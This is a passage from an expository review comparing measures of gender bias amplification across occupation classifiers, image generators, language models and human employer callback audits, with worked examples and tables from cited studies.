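Increases and decreases can cancel out when signed changes are added up. In *Men Also Do Laundry*, Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2022) trained a model on pictures of digits with artificial marks. The changes for two of the marks were +0.61 and −0.60, but the 2017 measure gave about zero. They use absolute values and report the variance alongside the average. They also count combinations of labels, because a dataset can balance women and men for each label but not for two together. In their photographs, "unloading"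 and "indoors" each lean male, but unloading indoors leans female.

Taking absolute values makes zero unambiguously the best score. It was not before, when a large negative score could mean that a model had erased a group from an activity. However, Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024) point out in *DPA* that the new measure cannot distinguish a rise in bias from a fall. The RMS gap has the same weakness, and reporting the results for each category as well solves the problem for both measures.

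Tokas and colleagues were more concerned with balanced data. If a dataset shows as many women as men cooking, the 2017 and 2021 measures detect no bias to amplify. But the women might wear hairnets more often, and a model could learn to connect hairnets, cooking and women. For an occupation classifier, the 2021 score on balanced data is always zero. Every sign is −1, and each extra woman labelled a nurse is one fewer labelled something else, so the changes add up to zero. Following Orgad and Belinkov's advice to balance the test set, and taking the baseline from it, would therefore give any classifier a perfect score.

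Their alternative, DPA, trains a second program to guess the task from a person's gender, first with the true tasks and then with the model's predictions. If Ψ is how well it guesses,

$$\text{DPA}_{A\to T} = \frac{\Psi_{\text{model}} - \Psi_{\text{data}}}{\Psi_{\text{model}} + \Psi_{\text{data}}}$$

On a balanced set of activity photographs, DPA ranked nine models in the same order as a separate test of how strongly gender influenced their predictions, while the 2021 measure was zero for all nine. This is good evidence that DPA detects a model's use of gender, but it doesn't show that the model's output is more lopsided. DPA also combines all categories into one total, so an increase for nurses could offset a decrease for surgeons. Tokas and colleagues themselves prefer the 2021 measure for hiring. If 200 men and 100 women apply and a quarter of each group is hired, the data count as unbiased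 under the 2021 measure but biased under DPA, because the numbers of men and women hired are unequal.

In *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025) extend the approach to captions, whose wording can carry a bias that counting people and objects would miss. They chose captions in which each object appeared equally often with women and men but the verbs differed, such as "lying" more often for men on beds and "sitting" more often for women. As they increased the difference in verbs, their measure of bias in the captions rose from 0.64 to 0.89, while the 2021 measure and DPA both stayed at 0.50, their value for no bias. An occupation classifier outputs only a label, so this refinement matters mainly for systems that write about people.

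Other refinements change what researchers compare the output with. *Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025) compares predicted with actual shares inside the test set, so that a different mix of people in the training data is not mistaken for amplification. Such a mismatch can account for much of the measured amplification. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) found that, across 62 occupations, an image generator's pictures were on average 12.6 percentage points further from 50% women than its training pictures. But training captions often mention gender, especially when it is unusual for the job, and the researchers' prompts never did. Comparing only with captions that resembled the prompts and left gender out reduced the average to 4.4 points.

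*An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* uses separately trained models as the baseline. It divides the gap in error between two groups under one shared model by the gap when each group has its own model, and a ratio above 1 counts as amplification. For occupations, this would mean training one classifier on women's biographies and another on men's. If female surgeons were still harder to recognise, that part of the gap would be attributed to the biographies. However, the women's classifier would have few surgeons to learn from, which could widen the baseline gap and make the shared classifier look better than it is.

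### The measures compared

The last column applies each measure to the invented occupation, with 1,000 women and 1,000 men in the dataset.

| Measure | What counts as no bias | Effect of base rates | Data needed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR ratio | Women and men in the occupation are equally likely to be recognised | None | Gender and predictions for people known to have the occupation | 0.67 (no bias = 1) |
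| Share among true positives | Women's share is the same as in the occupation | The same TPR ratio moves the share most when the genders are close to even | As above | 14.3% against 20% |
| Share among all assigned | Women's share is the same as in the occupation | The base rate is the standard of comparison | Gender of everyone assigned, and a base rate | 20% against 20% |
| Directional amplification, gender to task | The difference between women's and men's rates of assignment is the same as in the data | Depends on the gender mix of the occupation and of the whole dataset | Gender and prediction for everyone, and true rates for each gender | −0.0075 (no bias = 0) |

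The first two measures always give the same result on whether there is a bias, but the third can give a different one. Only the third can be calculated without the true occupations of the people being assessed, provided the base rate comes from labour statistics. An employer could use it to check a list of candidates as soon as the list arrives, but would not learn how many qualified women were missing from the list.

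### Which zero is the right one?

The measures give conflicting results partly because researchers disagree about what an unbiased system would do. The term "bias amplification" doesn't specify which standard is meant. Proskurina and colleagues use it to describe their subject, but their main measure is the TPR gap, which tests whether a classifier recognizes women and men in the same occupation at equal rates.

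One position is that a system should treat qualified people equally. This doesn't require judging whether the present share of women is fair, and it protects the ten women in the example who lose a chance. But it doesn't account for the wrong labels, so it allows a list with too few women.

Another possible goal is for a system to reproduce present shares faithfully. Wang and Russakovsky note that this goal never conflicts with accuracy, since a perfect classifier has no amplification, and it separates what the model adds from what was already in the data. Zhao and colleagues based their remedy on this goal, and *Fair in Mind, Fair in Action?* (2026) scores image generators higher the closer their output is to US labour statistics. *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026) objects that nothing in the data or the output determines the right target, and that choosing current occupational shares implicitly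 makes matching the existing labour market the goal.

Wang and Russakovsky had a language model fill in "he" or "she" in sentences about occupations, and showed that the amplification measured depends heavily on the standard of comparison. For the same outputs, amplification was 0.137 relative to an equal split, 0.037 relative to Wikipedia, and −0.125 relative to US labour statistics. They also warn against using the measure when the standard comes from records that are themselves unjust, as arrest records may be, because matching them could make a model unfair.

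The remaining position is that a system should move its output towards balance, which requires someone to decide how far. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) leaves the target open. It tests an equal split, a moderate skew, and, only as a stress test, an extreme in which one group receives most or all of the images. *Who Should Be Generated?* proposes giving every person in a chosen population equal weight, but argues that even this only sets a target and does not establish whether the result is fair.

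Much of this argument is about image generators, which depict imaginary people with no true gender to get wrong. An occupation classifier labels real people, which limits how far it can balance the numbers of men and women. To match the 140 men on the example's list, it would have to list 140 women, at least 100 of them wrongly. But in this example it could treat men and women equally and still reproduce their true shares. If it found 30 of the 40 women and wrongly added five instead of 15, both TPRs would be 75%, both precisions would be 85.7%, and women would still be 20% of the list.

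An employer who wants balance can then choose equal numbers of women and men from the list. With the original classifier, a balanced shortlist of qualified people could have at most 40 names, because the classifier found only 20 of the women. With the improved classifier, the shortlist could have 60.

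## What does the comparison show for image generators, language models and employers?

An image generator has no TPR, because the surgeon in a generated picture is not a real person whom the system could fail to recognise. Researchers therefore plot the share of women (or men) in the output for each occupation on the vertical axis instead. A high correlation for a classifier means that recognition increasingly favours women as their share of the occupation rises, but for a generator it means only that occupations with more women in reality also have more women in the pictures, so a generator that matched reality exactly would have a correlation of 1.

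So would many generators that don't match it, including three of these four invented ones.

| Real share of women | Faithful | Exaggerated | Flattened | Fewer women everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| 30% | 30% | 25% | 40% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| 70% | 70% | 75% | 60% | 60% |
| 90% | 90% | 100% | 70% | 80% |
| **Correlation** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Slope** | 1 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
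| **Average difference from reality** | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 points |

The pictures exaggerate the differences between occupations if the slope is above 1 and shrink them if it is below 1. The last generator has a slope of 1, but its share of women is ten percentage points below the real share in every occupation. It therefore amplifies the imbalance where most workers are men and reduces it where most are women. These effects are visible only in the difference from the real share.

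Subtracting the real share from the output share makes the plot easier to compare with the one for classifiers. If a straight line with intercept *a* and slope *b* describes the output, then

$$\pi_{\text{out}} - \pi = a + (b-1)\,\pi$$

When the vertical axis shows the gap, a generator that reflects base rates gives a flat line at zero, and so does a classifier with equal recognition.

### Image generators

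Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, asked 13 commercial image generators for pictures of people in 75 professions without mentioning gender. A third of the professions were stereotypically male, a third stereotypically female and a third neither. A language model judged whether each picture showed a man, and it agreed with a human rater on 135 of 140 pictures. Across the professions, the share of men in the pictures correlated at 0.87 with US labour data and 0.89 with global data.

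Those correlations are strong, but the pictures still contained too many men.

| Professions | Men in US employment | Men in the pictures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 81.1% | 93.0% | +11.9 points |
| Neither | 49.8% | 68.3% | +18.5 points |
| Stereotypically female | 17.0% | 22.5% | +5.5 points |

According to the paper's text, the generators showed 5.6 points *fewer* men than the US data in stereotypically female professions, which would mean that they amplified female majorities too. But the paper's averages show about 5.5 points more men. The published figure of −5.6 probably means that the share of the majority, women, was lower than in the US data. Either way, the difference in those professions is too small to distinguish from chance, unlike the difference in stereotypically male professions.

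A line between the averages for male and female professions has a slope of 1.10, so the generators exaggerated the differences between professions only modestly. The correlation of 0.87 is partly due to the choice of professions, because including many from the two extremes raises it. Within each of the three groups, the correlation was between 0.39 and 0.55. Each generator made one picture per profession, so each profession's share is based on at most 13 pictures.

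Contreras also scores each generator on how much further its pictures are from an even gender split than the labour data. The score is a percentage, averaged over male and female professions.

| Share of men in the pictures | Female professions | Neither | Male professions | All | Score (US data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gen-4 (Runway) | 4% | 40% | 96% | 47% | +44% |
| Recraft V3 | 24% | 96% | 100% | 73% | +20% |
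| Nova Canvas (Amazon) | 38% | 44% | 64% | 49% | −59% |

Gen-4 and Nova Canvas both showed men in just under half of their pictures, yet Gen-4 had the highest score of all 13 generators and Nova Canvas the lowest. Recraft V3's score combines an increase of 61% in male professions with a decrease of 21% in female ones. The score nearly equals the slope minus 1 because the two groups of professions are about equally far from 50%. Like the slope, it can miss an overall shift towards men.

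Contreras takes Nova Canvas as evidence that developers can prevent stereotyping, most likely by rewriting prompts or filtering pictures. That is plausible, but the study tested only the finished products, and each figure for a group of professions comes from at most 25 pictures. Contreras also works for Aymara, which makes the testing software.

*A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* covers many more occupations, with up to 200 pictures of each from every model. For the 365 occupations with US labour data, it records whether the majority gender had a larger share of the pictures than of the workforce. The published percentages are fractions of all 365 occupations. Recalculated for each kind of majority, they are:

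| Model | Male majorities amplified | Female majorities amplified |
|---|---|---|
| Flux | 86% | 61% |
| Flux-Schnell | 88% | 63% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 85% | 53% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 79% | 42% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 82% | 41% |

All five models amplified most of the male majorities, while the results for female majorities were mixed. A general shift towards men could explain only part of this pattern, because it would not amplify any female majorities.

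These counts ignore the size of a change, so one point counts the same as forty. An occupation in the "reduced" category may also have gone past an even split. About 40% of US dentists are women, but in three of the five models women dominated the pictures of dentists, which the paper defines as a share of at least 70%. That counts as reducing the male majority, even though the pictures are further from balance than the profession.

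*Newer Is Not Fairer* compares four generations of one family of image generators. It uses 20 occupations, 10 historically male and 10 historically female, with 100 pictures of each per model. The paper reports how far women's share of the pictures falls below their share in US labour statistics, and one can work out their average share of the pictures from that gap.

| | Women in historically male occupations | Women in historically female occupations | Slope between the two |
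|---|---|---|---|
| US workforce | 20% | 81% | 1 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 7% | 40% | 0.54 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 4% | 41% | 0.60 |
| SDXL | 3% | 35% | 0.52 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 5% | 55% | 0.82 |

Every slope is below 1, which makes the models seem to reduce occupational differences, but they do so by showing too few women in occupations with many women. In the US, 82% of social workers are women, but Stable Diffusion 2.1 showed women in only 22% of its pictures of them. Nearly half of scientists are women, but no model showed more than 18%. Pilots are one of the few exceptions, with the three older models showing a slightly higher share of women than the labour statistics.

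Stable Diffusion 3 Medium has the steepest slope and is also the closest to the real shares. The average shortfall of women fell from 27 points in the oldest model to 20 in the newest. The paper's own stereotype score, the average distance from an even split, barely changed, going from 28.9 points to 29.1. A female majority raises this score as much as a male one does, and the newest model showed more women in jobs such as nurse and receptionist.

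The slopes in this study are well below 1, while the slope for Contreras's 13 generators is slightly above 1. Both the models and the occupations differ between the two studies, so it is hard to say why the slopes differ. All three image studies found that generators show too many men overall, which a correlation cannot show.

### Text from language models

*How far can bias go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) compares a language model's output with its training data, which the developers of the model, OLMo 7B, had published. For each of 220 occupations, the researchers sampled up to 100,000 documents and counted how often words for women and men appeared in the same sentence as the occupation. Words for women outnumbered words for men for only 28 occupations. The researchers then had three versions of the model write about people in each occupation: the base model, which has only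 learned to continue text; a version fine-tuned on example instructions and answers; and Instruct, which was trained further on people's or models' preferences between answers.

| Change in women's share from the training data, in points | Base | Fine-tuned | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 220 occupations | −8.5 | +10.5 | +27.1 |
| Installation and repair | −14.1 | −3.4 | +7.1 |
| Construction and extraction | −7.3 | +4.9 | +10.0 |
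| Healthcare practitioners | −12.6 | +19.1 | +37.0 |
| Architecture and engineering | −7.1 | +20.7 | +50.9 |
| Life and social science | −5.4 | +31.6 | +51.8 |

The base model's output correlated strongly with the training data but included even fewer women. In the later versions, the correlation was only moderate because women's share rose unevenly, by a lot in science and engineering and much less in manual trades.

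Thaler and colleagues define any increase in women's share as amplification, which is misleading when women start as a small minority. In architecture and engineering, their share was about 19% in the training data and about 70% in the output of the Instruct version. The output overshoots an even split but is somewhat closer to it than the training data. Across all occupations, the average distance from an even split was 35 points for the base model, 21 after fine-tuning and 25 for Instruct.

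The versions also received different prompts. The base model finished sentences such as "The engineer works", while the other two answered requests such as one to describe a good candidate for a job. Some of the difference between the base model and the others may come from the wording of the prompts.

Two years later, Gadhia and colleagues found the opposite pattern in the base model of OLMo 3, a newer model in the same family. They asked the 7-billion-parameter version for short narratives about workers whose gender the prompt didn't specify, and used a second language model to identify the gender. In nearly all of the 84 occupations, even the base model's narratives had a higher share of women than in US labour statistics.

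They then followed 15 of these occupations through three further stages of training: fine-tuning on example answers, training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and rewarding the model for solving tasks that a program can check. The odds of a female character were 2.31 times the base model's after the first stage, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. If the base model wrote about women half of the time for an occupation, that share would therefore rise to 70%, then 73%, then 76%.

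The rise from one later stage to the next is uncertain, because the 95% intervals for the three ratios overlap considerably (1.72 to 3.11, 1.65 to 4.65 and 2.14 to 4.62). The large jump after the base model is statistically clear, but here too the base model had a different prompt. Gadhia and colleagues could not trace the jump to the fine-tuning data, where most of the 15 occupations appeared more often with men.

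The stereotypes remained through all three stages. The odds of a female character were 8.2 times as high for secretaries as for artists, and only 0.006 times as high for carpenters as for artists. These differences are so large that tripling the odds for every occupation changes their order very little. A model's output can therefore correlate highly with labour statistics even if it writes about too many women in almost every occupation.

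Counting characters also doesn't measure how a model describes them. When the prompt stated the gender, the base model's stories about women varied slightly more in content than its stories about men, but after each later stage the stories about men varied more.

### Human employers

Researchers can measure a similar gap for employers with an audit experiment. They send fictitious job applications to real employers, assign the applicant's gender at random and count how many women and men get a callback (a positive response). Because gender is the only systematic difference between the applicants, the difference in callbacks resembles the causal gap that Chen and colleagues measured by swapping gender words in biographies.

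*Gender composition predicts gender bias* (Galos and Coppock, 2023) reanalyses 57 such experiments from around the world. The results had seemed contradictory. In 37 of the experiments women got more callbacks than men, and in the other 20 they got fewer. On average, being a woman raised the callback rate by 1.2 points. Galos and Coppock split the experiments by occupation, which gave them 298 estimates, and fitted a line against the share of women in each occupation, mostly for the same country and year:

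$$\text{women's callback rate} - \text{men's callback rate} = -3.02 + 8.15\,\pi \quad \text{(in points)}$$

The line predicts a disadvantage of three points for female applicants in an occupation with almost no women, and an advantage of five points in one with almost no men. The slope has a standard error of 1.50, and it stayed between 7.5 and 8.7 when the researchers allowed for differences between countries, years or experiments.

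The line crosses zero at about 37% women. Between 37% and 50%, women are the minority but get more callbacks than men, so employers' choices move the gender mix towards balance if the mix of applicants matches that of the occupation. Below 37% and above 50%, the predicted bias increases the imbalance.

These are predictions for an average occupation. In the fitted model, the true effects vary around the line with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, so even among occupations with almost no women, roughly one in five would favour female applicants. Single experiments are usually too small to detect the pattern. Galos and Coppock could estimate a separate slope for 37 experiments, and only seven slopes were statistically significant.

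Galos and Coppock think that the same forces probably produce both the bias and the share of women in an occupation, since employers who prefer men will hire mostly men. They do not claim that the share causes the bias. With an occupation classifier, researchers can test for such an effect by changing the imbalance in the training data. Audits of employers stop at the callback, so they miss any bias in interviews or promotions.

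Park and Oh (2025), in *Getting a Foot in the Door*, repeated the analysis for the United States alone, with 37 experiments and 243,202 applications. They used the ratio of men's callback rate to women's instead of the difference. Over whole experiments, the ratio was about 0.95, too close to 1 to show a preference for either gender. Across occupations, the share of women again predicted which gender employers favoured, while wage, prestige and skill level did not.

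The evidence is stronger for bias against men in mostly female occupations than for bias against women in mostly male ones. Men who applied for nursing jobs got callbacks at 47% of the women's rate. By the odds formula for compounding, if men were 10% of equally qualified applicants, they would be only 5% of those called back. The estimates for engineers and lawyers favour men by a wide margin but come from few applications. The intervals for these and every other occupation where the estimate favours men are consistent with no bias.

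Park and Oh found the link with the share of women among White applicants but no significant link among Black applicants, though they warn that the estimates for Black applicants are imprecise. The international results show the opposite pattern. Galos and Coppock estimated a steeper slope for applicants from ethnic minorities (9.1) than for those from the majority (5.7), but that difference could also be due to chance. It is therefore unclear whether the pattern depends on race.

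### Language models that rank CVs

A language model that screens applicants does not necessarily copy the employers' pattern. JobFair, a benchmark published by Ze Wang and colleagues in 2024, tests how commercial language models rank CVs. Gadhia and colleagues report that the models consistently favoured women in several industries, and interpret this as a sign that later training can overcompensate for earlier bias.

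The gap correlation does not change when every gap shifts by the same amount, so it could miss such a preference entirely. If a model shortlisted 33% of qualified women and 30% of qualified men in every occupation, any correlation would be noise. The shortlists would be slightly more balanced than the applicants where women are the minority and less balanced where they are the majority, but qualified men would have a lower chance than qualified women in every occupation.
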